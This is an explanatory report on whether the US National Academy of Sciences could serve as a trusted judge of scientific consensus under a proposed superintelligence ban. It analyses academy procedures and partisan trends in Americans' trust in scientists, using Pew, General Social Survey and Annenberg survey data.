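# Public and Partisan Trust in Science Academies as Judges of Disputed Risks

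## Science academies and the proposal to let scientific agreement decide on superintelligence

A science academy is a self-governing body of scientists that elects its own members, honours research, and advises government and the public. Governments have long asked academies about disputed risks, from vaccine safety to climate change. An academy's published verdict on whether a technology or an exposure is safe can be called a ruling, though it has no legal force of its own. Since October 2025 a campaign has asked governments to forbid superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. A national academy is a natural body to ask whether scientists agree, but it is much less clear whether voters and politicians would believe its answer, especially where trust in scientists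 differs by party, as it does in the United States.

Most of the surveys and experiments on that question are American, so the US National Academy of Sciences is the main example. Abraham Lincoln signed its charter on 3 March 1863, during the Civil War. The academy says the charter created an "independent honorary and consulting body" that must advise any government department that asks, without payment. The charter, as quoted in the academy's *Founding and Early Work*, requires it to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art". The charter also capped membership at fifty, but Congress removed the cap in 1870.

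The National Academy of Sciences is still a private body. A Council of 17 members governs it, according to its *About the NAS*. Sister academies for engineering (1964) and medicine (1970) work under the same charter. Together, the three form the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies), which write the advisory reports. The Royal Society, which dates from 1660, is the United Kingdom's national academy, and its Fellows elect new Fellows. Germany's Leopoldina dates from 1652 and became the country's national academy in 2008.

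### How the National Academies reach a verdict

The National Academies come closest to issuing a ruling when they publish a consensus study, in which a committee of volunteer experts examines the evidence on a fixed set of questions and reports what it can agree on. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, as it stood in 2016, a sponsor, usually a federal agency, requests a study and works with Academies staff on a "statement of task" that sets out the exact questions, the cost and the timetable. An executive committee of the governing board must approve the task, often changes it, and occasionally rejects a study as badly framed. After that the sponsor has no control over the work, so its greatest influence is over the wording of the task. For example, a study of whether anyone can build superintelligence safely would differ from a study of whether AI researchers agree that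 someone can.

Staff then collect nominations for the committee, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, which the Academies post for public comment. Members serve unpaid and as individuals. Staff expect members to hold views and try to balance them across the committee, but a conflict of interest, which is ordinarily financial, disqualifies a person except in rare cases that the Academies must disclose. This rule would be a problem for a committee on superintelligence, since many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for companies that would profit from a "safe" ruling.

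The committee gathers evidence in meetings that are mostly open, and it puts outsiders' written submissions in a public file. This openness is partly a legal requirement. In 1997, after a lawsuit by the Animal Legal Defense Fund, Congress exempted the institution from most of the law on federal advisory committees but kept the duty to gather information in public. The committee deliberates in private to shield its members from sponsors and interest groups, so outsiders cannot see how it gets from the evidence to its verdict.

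Outside experts then review the draft anonymously. Under National Academies guidelines, they judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept it, and one or two monitors check the responses. The sponsor and the public receive the finished report, which names the reviewers, and the sponsor has no chance to suggest changes. Any committee member who disagrees may publish a dissent. According to the front matter of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), a consensus report represents the National Academies' own position on the task, not just the opinion of the people who wrote it.

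An academy's ruling would still be only advice, because the charter requires the academy to answer the government but does not require the government to follow the answer. A department can ignore a report, and Congress can pass laws that go against it. A legislature would first have to pass a statute tying some consequence to the ruling for it to have any automatic effect. One example is a ban that lapses when the academy finds the technology safe.

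### A ban that waits for scientists

The proposal for such a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. It launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence and to lift the ban only once it has "strong public buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. More than 71,000 people have signed. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon on the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's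 national security adviser. Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted development to wait for scientific agreement.

The Statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agree. It does not mention an academy, a regulator or a vote of researchers, and its stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, defended its vagueness in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025). He took it as a declaration of common sense, with the detailed policy still to come. Critics saw the missing detail as the central problem.

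One of those critics was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In late 2025 he debated Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark proposed a system modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Companies would have to demonstrate safety to independent experts with no money at stake. This would be a standing licensing regulator, unlike an academy, which reports on request. Ball replied that speculation cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting, and under a ban only a specially sanctioned group could do so, which he thought dangerous in itself. He also expected democratic politics to stretch the meaning of "safe" until a regulator was asking whether a model causes job losses.

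Other detailed proposals for a ban also give the role of judge to someone other than a science academy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty run by an Executive Council of states, with the United States and China as its initial members. It lists an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, but leaves the details open. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban, with no clause that would end it if scientists agreed. Their separate pause on advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The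 department's own expert board would provide scientific advice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A House bill of December 2025 does involve the National Academy of Sciences, but BillTrack50's *HR6402* (2025) describes a programme of grants for safe AI research, with no role for the academy as judge.

The Statement can thus be read as giving the job to an academy, though nobody has yet tried this. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists the institution's recent AI work on responsible use in research, the future of work, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but does not list a study of whether superintelligence can be safe.

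An academy has some advantages as the judge of scientific agreement, since it already has legal standing, screens for conflicts of interest and has a procedure for turning experts' disagreements into a report. But a consensus study records agreement within one committee, whereas the Statement asks for agreement across science, and a well-chosen committee could agree while the field stayed split. The National Academies' current principles also say that they will not take on work for which the evidence base is insufficient, and that they will avoid projects that would require value judgments. A study of superintelligence could be ruled out by both principles. If Ball is right that the evidence only comes from building a superintelligence, a committee would have little to review. And how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment on which even the Statement's supporters differ. In the quotations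 that Hardin collected, Bengio wants systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", while Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, asks for "adequate safety measures", so a committee could find that the technology met Russell's standard but not Bengio's. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a risk far below today's.

An academy could avoid some of this by reporting only whether scientists agree and leaving elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. That task would be more modest and probably easier to defend, but it would give the public a less direct answer than "safe" or "unsafe".

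### Why belief matters whichever way the ruling goes

If the academy ruled that developers can build superintelligence safely, it would certify scientific consensus, but the Statement also requires public buy-in. If a large part of the public thought that AI companies had captured the committee, there would be no buy-in, and the ban would stay under the Statement's terms. A government could still lift it against its voters' wishes. Public belief in the safety finding would not be enough to secure buy-in either. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the Statement, called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and a safety finding would not address the first two objections.

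An "unsafe" ruling would also depend on public trust, though it looks easier to sustain because the ban is the default and would formally continue whether or not anyone believed the academy. Legislators could still repeal it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ban would mean losing benefits from AI, surrendering the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think the halt might have to last for decades. Over that time, companies, investors and some scientists would argue against it at every election, and the public would have to believe the academy again each time. The Sanders and Casar bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years, which would be hard to keep in law if half the country thought the finding behind them was partisan.

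A government may reject a measure that many individual politicians support. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the British House of Commons and House of Lords, from several parties, asked the prime minister to back a bill against superintelligence. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

### The steps from a ruling to its effect

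Several things have to happen before a report changes anything. People have to hear about it and recognise the body that issued it, or at least understand what kind of body it is. They have to trust that body and also revise their own view of the risk, since a person can respect a source without changing their mind. Finally, politicians have to act, or refrain from acting, in response.

Fewer people remain at each step between hearing of a ruling and being persuaded by it. To take invented figures, if half of adults heard of a ruling, half of those recognised the academy, half of those trusted it and half of those changed their minds, the ruling would have persuaded one adult in sixteen. Not everyone goes through these steps, however. Someone who has never heard of the National Academies may still respond to a headline that "scientists" have found something, and many people will hear of the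 ruling only through a politician or broadcaster they already follow. Politicians can also act on a report that almost no voter has noticed, and the intended reader is often a government department. Under its 1863 charter, the academy reports to departments, and the charter makes no provision for persuading citizens. Neil Shubin, who became president of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026, told Zimmer (2026) that one of his tasks is to open the academy up to the general public, so the present leadership evidently thinks it isn't open enough now.

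The word "trust" covers three different things in this chain, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Pollsters measure trust in scientists as a whole profession by asking how much confidence people have in them to act in the public's interest. Respondents may be thinking of a family doctor, a climate researcher or a scientist they have seen on television, but probably not of an academy committee in Washington.

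Trust in an institution is trust in a particular organization, and it can depend on that organization's funding, leaders and past reports. A person can think well of scientists but badly of the National Academies, perhaps because federal agencies pay for most of the studies. Many people will have no opinion of the institution, and the answers of people who are pressed for one in a survey may reflect little more than their feelings about science or government.

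Acceptance of a claim is narrower still. It means believing that a particular exposure or technology is dangerous. Acceptance and trust do not always go together. Someone who dislikes academies may accept an "unsafe" ruling on AI because it matches what they already feared. An engineer at an AI company may admire the National Academies, have served on one of their committees, and still conclude that the committee on superintelligence got it wrong.

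## American trust in scientists before and after COVID-19

Most of what researchers know about American trust in scientists comes from two long-running surveys, which ask different questions. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, runs the older one, the General Social Survey. Since 1973, its interviewers have asked how much confidence people have in "the people running" a list of institutions, including "the scientific community". Respondents can choose a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any, according to the survey's codebook entry, *consci*. NORC now asks the question to only part of each sample (2,193 of 3,309 people in 2024).

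Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked since 2016 how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". Respondents can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, or none at all. Pew surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025, of whom 2,565 rated "scientists" and the rest rated "medical scientists".

Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, which it recruits by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses. In *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) report that 87% of the panelists Pew approached completed the October 2025 survey. The rate drops to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights its results by party, education and 2024 vote, among other things. If people who distrust institutions are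 less likely to join than others in their party, this weighting would not correct for their absence, and true levels of trust could be somewhat lower than the published ones.

Pew asks about scientists' motives, while the General Social Survey asks about the leaders of the scientific community. Neither question measures whether people think scientists are usually right. A person could believe that scientists mean well and still expect them to misjudge a new technology.

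The surveys also word their middle answers differently, which affects the headline numbers a good deal. "Only some confidence" sounds grudging, while "a fair amount" sounds like mild approval. If "only some" counts as favourable, the unweighted counts in *consci*, excluding people who didn't know, show favourable answers slipping from a very high 93% in 2018 to 87% in 2024. But the share with strong confidence ("a great deal") fell by about a fifth, from 45% to 36%, and the share with hardly any roughly doubled, from 7% to 13%. Both descriptions are accurate, and Pearson (2026) gives both in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a feature in the journal Nature. Strong confidence may be the better guide to how people would take a ruling they would rather not believe, though neither survey tests this.

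### When the parties separated

For most of the survey's history, Democrats did not have more confidence in the scientific community than Republicans did. In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in it, according to a summary from Harvard Kennedy School (2026). *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the point when Democrats overtook Republicans to about 2008, and Pearson puts it between 2005 and 2010.

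Trust split by ideology before it split by party. Gauchat's *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* examines the General Social Survey from 1974 to 2010 and finds that differences between social groups were largely stable, except that conservatives lost trust. The blog post *Separate ways* (2025) compares self-described liberals and conservatives and finds no consistent difference in the 1970s and 1980s, a gap that grew slowly from the 1990s, and a sharp widening in the most recent surveys. The ideological split could come first because conservatives took time to gather in one party.

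Between 2018 and 2021, confidence in science rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, leaving the national average unchanged. AP-NORC's *Major declines in the public's confidence in science* (2023) reports that 48% of adults had a great deal of confidence in both years. The share went from 55% to 64% among Democrats and from 45% to 34% among Republicans, with the 2021 party figures taken from the Los Angeles Times' *Americans' trust in science now deeply polarized, poll shows* (2022). In 2022 it fell to 53% among Democrats, 22% among Republicans and 39% nationally. The partisan gap had tripled in four years, from 10 points to 31.

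The 2021 reading is the least reliable of these, because NORC changed its methods during the pandemic. The change shows in the number of "don't know" answers, which fell from 55 in 2018 to 4 in 2021. But the gap was just as wide in 2022, when NORC brought back some in-person interviews. *The widening political divide over science*, a preprint that uses the 2024 survey, finds that confidence has fallen among conservatives, Republicans and regular churchgoers, and now among moderates too.

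### Pew's series from 2019 to 2025

Pew's surveys are more frequent, so they show more precisely when the change happened. Kennedy and Kikuchi give the figures below, in percent. "Favourable" means a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, and each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Survey | All adults, favourable | Republicans, favourable | Democrats, favourable | Gap in points | Republicans, strong | Democrats, strong | Gap in points |
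|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | 86 | 82 | 91 | 9 | 27 | 43 | 16 |
| Apr 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 6 | 27 | 52 | 25 |
| Nov 2020 | 84 | 77 | 91 | 14 | 22 | 55 | 33 |
| Dec 2021 | 77 | 63 | 90 | 27 | 13 | 43 | 30 |
| Sep 2022 | 77 | 63 | 89 | 26 | 15 | 41 | 26 |
| Oct 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 | 25 | 11 | 37 | 26 |
| Oct 2024 | 76 | 66 | 88 | 22 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Oct 2025 | 77 | 65 | 90 | 25 | 13 | 44 | 31 |

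Nearly all of the decline in Republican confidence occurred between April 2020 and December 2021, when the share giving favourable answers fell by 22 points. It fell 8 points by November 2020 and another 14 over the next 13 months. The vaccination campaign and a change of president both fell within that second period, and Pew has no reading in between that would separate their effects. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the December 2021 result, since Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 14,497 adults for that wave. Republican confidence has since stayed between 61% and 66%.

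The share of Democrats giving favourable answers was almost the same in April 2020 (91%) and October 2025 (90%). The share with strong confidence changed much more, rising from 43% before the pandemic to 55% in November 2020 and then falling back. In April 2020, the parties were already 25 points apart on strong confidence but only 6 points apart on favourable answers, so favourable answers alone would have suggested a near-consensus.

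Strong confidence in scientists varies widely with education among Democrats but hardly at all among Republicans. In October 2025, 56% of Democrats with a college degree had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of Democrats without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 15% and 13%. Democrats also differ by race, with 56% of White Democrats but only 29% of Black Democrats expressing strong confidence. Much of the Democratic coalition therefore gives scientists qualified approval, while strong confidence is more common among White Democrats and among college graduates.

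In July 2026, the latest Pew reading that Pearson cited was still from October 2025. Two polls by other organizations since then do not point to a large change. Research!America (2026), which lobbies for medical research, polled adults with the firm Zogby in January 2026 and reported that confidence in scientists had risen by 5 points in a year, from 78%. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) found that 68% of 1,000 adults at least somewhat agreed in May 2026 that they "trust science and scientists". Verasight offered a neutral answer, which 19% chose, and Pew offers none, so the 68% figure is not evidence that trust fell.

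### How precisely Pew measures the gap

Sampling error is larger for the gap than for either party's figure, since the gap inherits the error of both. If a share p₁ of one party and p₂ of the other give a favourable answer, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the effective sample sizes. An effective sample size is the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same precision as the real, weighted sample. It is smaller than the head count, because weighting makes some respondents count for more than others.

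Pew does not list effective sample sizes, but readers can calculate them from its margins of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 0.98/√n, where n is the effective sample size. For the half of the October 2025 sample that rated scientists, the margins are 3.5 points for Republicans and 3.4 for Democrats. This gives effective sizes of n₁ = (0.98/0.035)² = 784 for Republicans and n₂ = (0.98/0.034)² ≈ 831 for Democrats, although at least 1,161 Republicans and 1,262 Democrats answered.

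With 65% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats favourable, the two terms are 0.65 × 0.35/784 = 0.000290 and 0.90 × 0.10/831 = 0.000108. Their sum is 0.000398, and its square root is 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that amount on either side of the 25-point gap, so the true gap probably lies between 21 and 29 points.

Small changes from year to year are therefore hard to interpret. The gap rose from 22 points in 2024 to 25 in 2025. If both waves had a standard error of 2.0 and were independent samples, the change between them would have a standard error of √2 × 2.0, or 2.8 points. Chance alone would often produce a rise of about 3 points. The widening from 6 points in April 2020 to 27 in December 2021 is too large to be due to chance, at more than seven times that standard error.

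### How a gap can open when nobody changes their mind

A partisan gap can grow because people change their view of scientists, or because people with different views change party. An invented example illustrates the second process, called sorting. If 90% of graduates and 60% of everyone else trust scientists, and graduates make up half of each party, trust is 75% in both parties. If people then switch parties so that one becomes 70% graduates and the other 30%, trust rises to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% in the first and falls to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69% in the second. This creates a 12-point gap even though nobody has changed their mind about scientists. In general, the gap equals the difference between the parties' shares of graduates (40 points here) multiplied by the difference in trust between graduates and everyone else (30 points).

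In *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) find that the same groups trusted scientists less throughout a half-century period: women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people, people without degrees, and the lower and working classes. But some of these groups changed how they vote, and education and religion mattered most. They argue that Republicans went from trusting scientists more than Democrats did to trusting them less as less trusting groups moved to the Republicans and more trusting ones to the Democrats.

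A 2023 survey cited in the Issues in Science and Technology essay fits that account. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that 52% of White evangelicals had confidence in scientists, compared with 69% of the public. The essay also suggests a more direct kind of sorting, in which distrust of scientists itself draws people to the right. If so, part of the partisan gap comes from distrust influencing party choice rather than the reverse.

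Sorting explains the changes after April 2020 much less well. Moving people between parties cannot change the national average, which fell by 10 points between April 2020 and December 2021. Trust among Republicans also fell too quickly for sorting to explain, from 85% to 63%. Departures alone could have caused that drop only if about 60 of every 100 Republicans had left the party, all of them people who trusted scientists. If arrivals alone had caused it, the party would have had to grow by more than a third, entirely with people who didn't trust scientists. Nothing close to either happened in those 20 months.

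Pew's education figures also suggest that sorting by degree can explain only a small part of today's partisan gap. In October 2025, 84% of graduates and 73% of other adults gave a favourable answer, a difference of 11 points. Even if the parties differed by 40 points in their share of graduates, as in the invented example, that would produce a gap of only 4 or 5 points out of 25. The parties also differ within each level of education. Among graduates, 96% of Democrats but only 70% of Republicans are favourable, and among people without degrees the figures are 86% and 63%. Sorting by religion could add to the total, but it would have to account for much of the gap.

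According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, the partisan gap grew "largely" because the parties' makeup changed. That claim is reasonable for the slow reversal between the 1970s and 2018, when the gap in the General Social Survey reached 10 points, but too strong for the 21 points added by 2022. James Druckman, a co-author of the study, told Pearson that this sorting partly explains the split.

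The gap between White and Black Americans' confidence in scientists narrowed from nine percentage points to two between April 2020 and October 2025. In Pew's data, confidence fell from 88% to 77% among White adults and from 79% to 75% among Black adults. Kennedy and Kikuchi attribute most of the convergence to White Republicans, whose confidence fell from 85% to 64%. Most of that decline came from people changing their minds.

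### What changed Republican minds

Pearson's interviewees blame politicians, among others. Gordon Gauchat, the sociologist behind the 2012 study of conservatives, told her that from the mid-1990s some politicians saw that they could mobilize voters who resented universities, partly over their cost. These politicians cast scientists as members of an elite that did not speak for ordinary people. Jennifer Benz of the AP-NORC Center says in *Confidence in science fell in 2022 while political divides persisted, poll shows* (Burakoff, 2023) that the poll's results by party show people taking cues from their leaders.

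Political attacks on science can also raise trust in it among the attackers' opponents. A team led by Jon Miller of the University of Michigan found that the share of Americans with low trust in scientific expertise rose from 3% in 2016 to 13% in 2020, but NCSE's *The Trump administration bent but didn't break American trust in science* reports that the share with high trust rose by more.

The argument that politicians are to blame for the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists rests mainly on timing, and that evidence is mixed. Donald Trump had been president for more than three years by April 2020, when 85% of Republicans still had confidence in scientists. His first years in office had little effect on that figure, whatever they did to climate or environmental science. Confidence fell sharply only when politicians were criticizing rules that affected everyone's daily life.

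Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than the science itself. Someone who opposes regulation will dislike a finding that puts regulation on the agenda. She also thinks scientists lost some trust by failing to warn that their conclusions might change. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) cites 2022 surveys in which 60% of Americans said shifting health guidance had confused them.

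Jamieson's explanation fits the timing better than any other, since most of the decline in Republicans' trust came when governments were introducing vaccine rules. If it is right, the resentment spread beyond the people who gave the advice, because scientists with no part in pandemic policy lost trust too. In October 2025, 69% of Republicans had confidence in medical scientists and 65% in scientists generally, a difference within sampling error. AI researchers on an academy committee would presumably be trusted somewhat less as a result.

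The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue more broadly that conservative distrust of science spills over from distrust of government. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology disputes this. First, Republicans' trust in government rises and falls depending on which party holds the White House, but their trust in science has not followed that pattern. Second, Republicans have also come to view business less favorably. The share with a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023, below the Democrats' 23%.

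Pew's latest wave supports the first objection. Between 2023 and 2025, as the presidency changed hands, the share who thought the United States was losing ground in science rose from 37% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 44% to 32% among Republicans. Republican confidence in scientists barely changed, from 66% in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency to 65% nine months into Trump's second term. Having a president from their own party did not restore Republicans' confidence, though Trump did little to encourage his supporters to trust scientists. He cited falling confidence in scientists in a 2025 executive order, and Pearson describes his administration using distrust of science to justify cutting research budgets.

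Part of the decline was not specific to science. Pew asks the same question about eight groups, and confidence in all eight fell between April 2020 and October 2023. Favourable ratings dropped by 17 points for school principals, 14 for scientists, 13 for business leaders, 11 for elected officials, 9 each for the military, the police and religious leaders, and 6 for journalists. The average drop for the seven groups other than scientists was between 10 and 11 points, so a general loss of trust might account for most of the national decline in trust in scientists. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) also shows declining confidence in institutions outside science. Between 2020 and 2026, confidence in the military fell from 72% to 61%, in the Supreme Court from 40% to 27%, and in large technology companies from 32% to 20%.

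This general fall explains less of the gap between the parties. Democratic confidence in scientists barely changed, and Republicans lost more confidence in science than in comparable institutions. According to AP-NORC, between 2018 and 2022 the share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence fell 10 points for education, 14 for medicine and 23 for the scientific community.

### Whether trust has collapsed

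Trump's order said that confidence in scientists had "fallen significantly" over the previous five years. Pew's surveys support this, but that period began in spring 2020, when confidence was at its highest since Pew began asking. In Pew's first survey, in mid-2016, 76% of adults gave a favourable answer and 21% had a great deal of confidence. In October 2025 the figures were 77% and 28%. Americans' overall trust in scientists therefore rose and then fell back to about its 2016 level. The comparison is a little rough because some people answered the 2016 survey by mail. Gallup's figure for the medical system also spiked, from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020, and is now 28%. It has declined since 2019, but measuring from 2020 makes the decline look almost three times as large.

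Americans also trust scientists more than many other groups. In October 2025 the public rated them about level with the military (75%) and far above journalists (47%), business leaders (37%) and elected officials (27%). Science was also one of only three institutions, of the 18 on Gallup's 2025 list, that a majority had confidence in. Pearson describes a survey of 68 countries in which the United States ranked in the top third for trust in scientists. Despite Republicans' doubts, 76% of them still call government spending on research a worthwhile investment.

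Only strong confidence in scientists among Republicans can fairly be said to have collapsed. It fell by about half in both surveys, from 45% in 2018 to 22% in 2022 in the General Social Survey, and from 27% in April 2020 to 13% in December 2021 in Pew's. The share of Republicans who say science has had a mostly positive effect on society also fell, from 70% in 2019 to 51% in 2025, while the share of Democrats who say so was 76% or 77% in both years.

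For the country as a whole, the evidence suggests that trust in scientists is high but politically divided. *Political polarization of trust in science* (Hyde, 2026) argues that trust and distrust have both increased and that the pandemic continued a long two-sided polarization. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024) finds that trust is high across the political spectrum but has diverged steadily since the 1990s, and much faster since 2018.

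Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats greatly underestimate how much Republicans trust scientists, and so think the partisan divide is more than twice its actual size. An academy or a Democratic politician who made the same mistake might not try to address Republicans, even though about two-thirds of them say they have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

### Whether scientists should take part in policy debates

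Trusting scientists' motives is different from wanting them to influence policy. In October 2024 Tyson and Kennedy asked half of a sample of 9,593 adults whether scientists should take an active role in public policy debates about scientific issues, or focus on establishing sound scientific facts and stay out of such debates. Overall, 51% favored an active role and 48% favored staying out. Among Democrats 67% favored an active role, compared with 35% of Republicans.

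The parties disagreed about scientists' role in policy before the gap in confidence widened. In January 2019, they were 9 points apart on confidence in scientists but 30 points apart on whether scientists should have a policy role, which 73% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported. By 2022, support had fallen to 66% among Democrats and 29% among Republicans, though Republican support has since partly recovered. Even if Republican confidence returned to its 2019 level, a majority of Republicans would probably still want scientists to stay out of policy.

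Only 43% of adults think scientists usually make better policy decisions on scientific issues than other people do (58% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans). Most of the rest think scientists' decisions are neither better nor worse. Half of adults say scientists make judgments based solely on the facts, while 49% say scientists' judgments are as likely to be biased as anyone else's (62% among Republicans). Only 52% of Republicans say "honest" describes most research scientists well, compared with 80% of Democrats, and 61% of Republicans say scientists feel superior to others.

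An academy that reported only whether scientists agree about superintelligence could say it was establishing facts, which is the job 64% of Republicans would give scientists. That defence would weaken if a law made a ban depend on the report, because the finding would then also decide the policy. The 34% of Republicans who think scientists already have too much influence in policy debates (compared with 7% of Democrats) would have an obvious reason to object.

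The parties also disagree about the public's role. Most Republicans (55%) say public opinion should play an important part in guiding policy on scientific issues, while most Democrats (59%) say it should not, because the issues are too complex for the average person to understand. Based on these figures, the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for scientific consensus would appeal more to Democrats, and its demand for public buy-in more to Republicans.

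## What people know and think of the academies themselves

Pew and NORC ask Americans about scientists and the scientific community, but not about the National Academies. There seems to be no published survey of how many Americans have heard of the institution or of confidence in it by party. The closest available evidence is a single question that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,650 adults in February 2026.

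### The one poll question that names the academy

Annenberg asked whose conclusion people would be more likely to accept if the National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about the causes of climate change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) presents the result as a two-to-one win for the academy. That is correct among people who picked a side, but they were only 44% of the sample. The same survey included two similar questions about doctors' associations and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with these results in percent:

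| Subject of the disagreement | Would accept the outside body | Would accept the federal agency | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of climate change | National Academy of Sciences, 30 | EPA, 14 | 20 | 36 |
| Vaccine safety | American Medical Association, 34 | CDC, 15 | 17 | 34 |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | American Academy of Pediatrics, 42 | CDC, 11 | 16 | 32 |

The academy did about as well as the American Medical Association, which 73% of the same respondents trusted for health information, so many people may trust the academy even though it scored only 30%. Some of that 30% may also never have heard of the National Academy of Sciences and guessed from its name that it consists of scientists. The 36% who weren't sure aren't good evidence of how many people know the academy, since almost as many were unsure when the choice was between the CDC and a doctors' association.

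The lack of a party breakdown is a bigger problem. In February 2026 the EPA was under Donald Trump, and the share of adults who trusted it on climate and health had fallen to 53%, from 73% in November 2023. Some of the academy's 30% may have been Democrats rejecting Trump's EPA, who might answer differently under a Democratic president.

Indirect evidence suggests that most people know little about scientific institutions. *What We Don't Know About Public Perceptions of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey in which 77% of respondents had heard about recent changes to federal science programs, but only 15% said they could give specifics. Awareness also fades, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Public Concern about Threats to Public Health and Science Remains Modest*. In March 2025, nearly 80% of people knew about firings of government scientists, but in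 September only 63% did. An advisory body that rarely makes the news is probably even less familiar. The National Academies do have readers outside government, as Hicks, Zullo and Asensio (2022) argue in *Widespread use of National Academies consensus reports by the American public*, but people who look for a report are not typical of the voters who would hear about a ruling on superintelligence.

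### Why confidence in scientists is a poor substitute

Pew's finding that 77% of adults have confidence in scientists can't stand in for a measure of trust in the academies, because trust in scientists can differ from trust in their institutions. In Annenberg's February 2026 survey, 67% of respondents had confidence in the career scientists at federal health agencies, but only 60% to 62% had confidence in the agencies themselves, and 43% in the agencies' leaders.

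Naming an institution doesn't always lower trust. The three medical associations in the survey scored between 73% and 82%, higher than the agencies' career scientists. The share of Republicans who would trust an academy could therefore be higher or lower than the 65% who have confidence in scientists.

### What the National Academies found when they studied trust

The National Academies have studied public confidence themselves, through a Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust that they formed in 2021. The resulting paper, *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024), is also about scientists in general. It combines Pew and General Social Survey trends with an Annenberg survey of 1,638 adults from February 2023. The survey used a nationally representative panel and had a margin of error of 3.2 points,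 according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Confidence in Science Remains High, But Public Questions Adherence to Science's Norms*. All six authors belong to or direct the Strategic Council, and the paper appeared in the National Academy of Sciences' own journal. The authors had an obvious interest in good news, though they also published many figures unfavorable to scientists.

They conclude that confidence in science has fallen about as much as confidence in other institutions, or less. That is a little generous, because in Pew's figures confidence in scientists fell somewhat more between 2020 and 2023 than the average for the other groups.

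The 2023 survey is more informative because it measures views of scientists' competence and bias separately. Some 81% of respondents agreed that scientists are competent and 70% that they are trustworthy. But only 42% agreed that scientists can "overcome their human and political biases", while 30% disagreed and the rest did neither. Only 42% said that scientists share their values, though just 13% disagreed. And 70% said that scientists will not publish a finding that goes against the interests of the organization running the study.

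These figures suggest that people who wanted to discredit an academy's ruling would do better to attack the committee's motives than its expertise. The National Academies try to address suspicion about motives with conflict-of-interest rules and by denying sponsors control over reports, but these safeguards can reassure only people who know about them.

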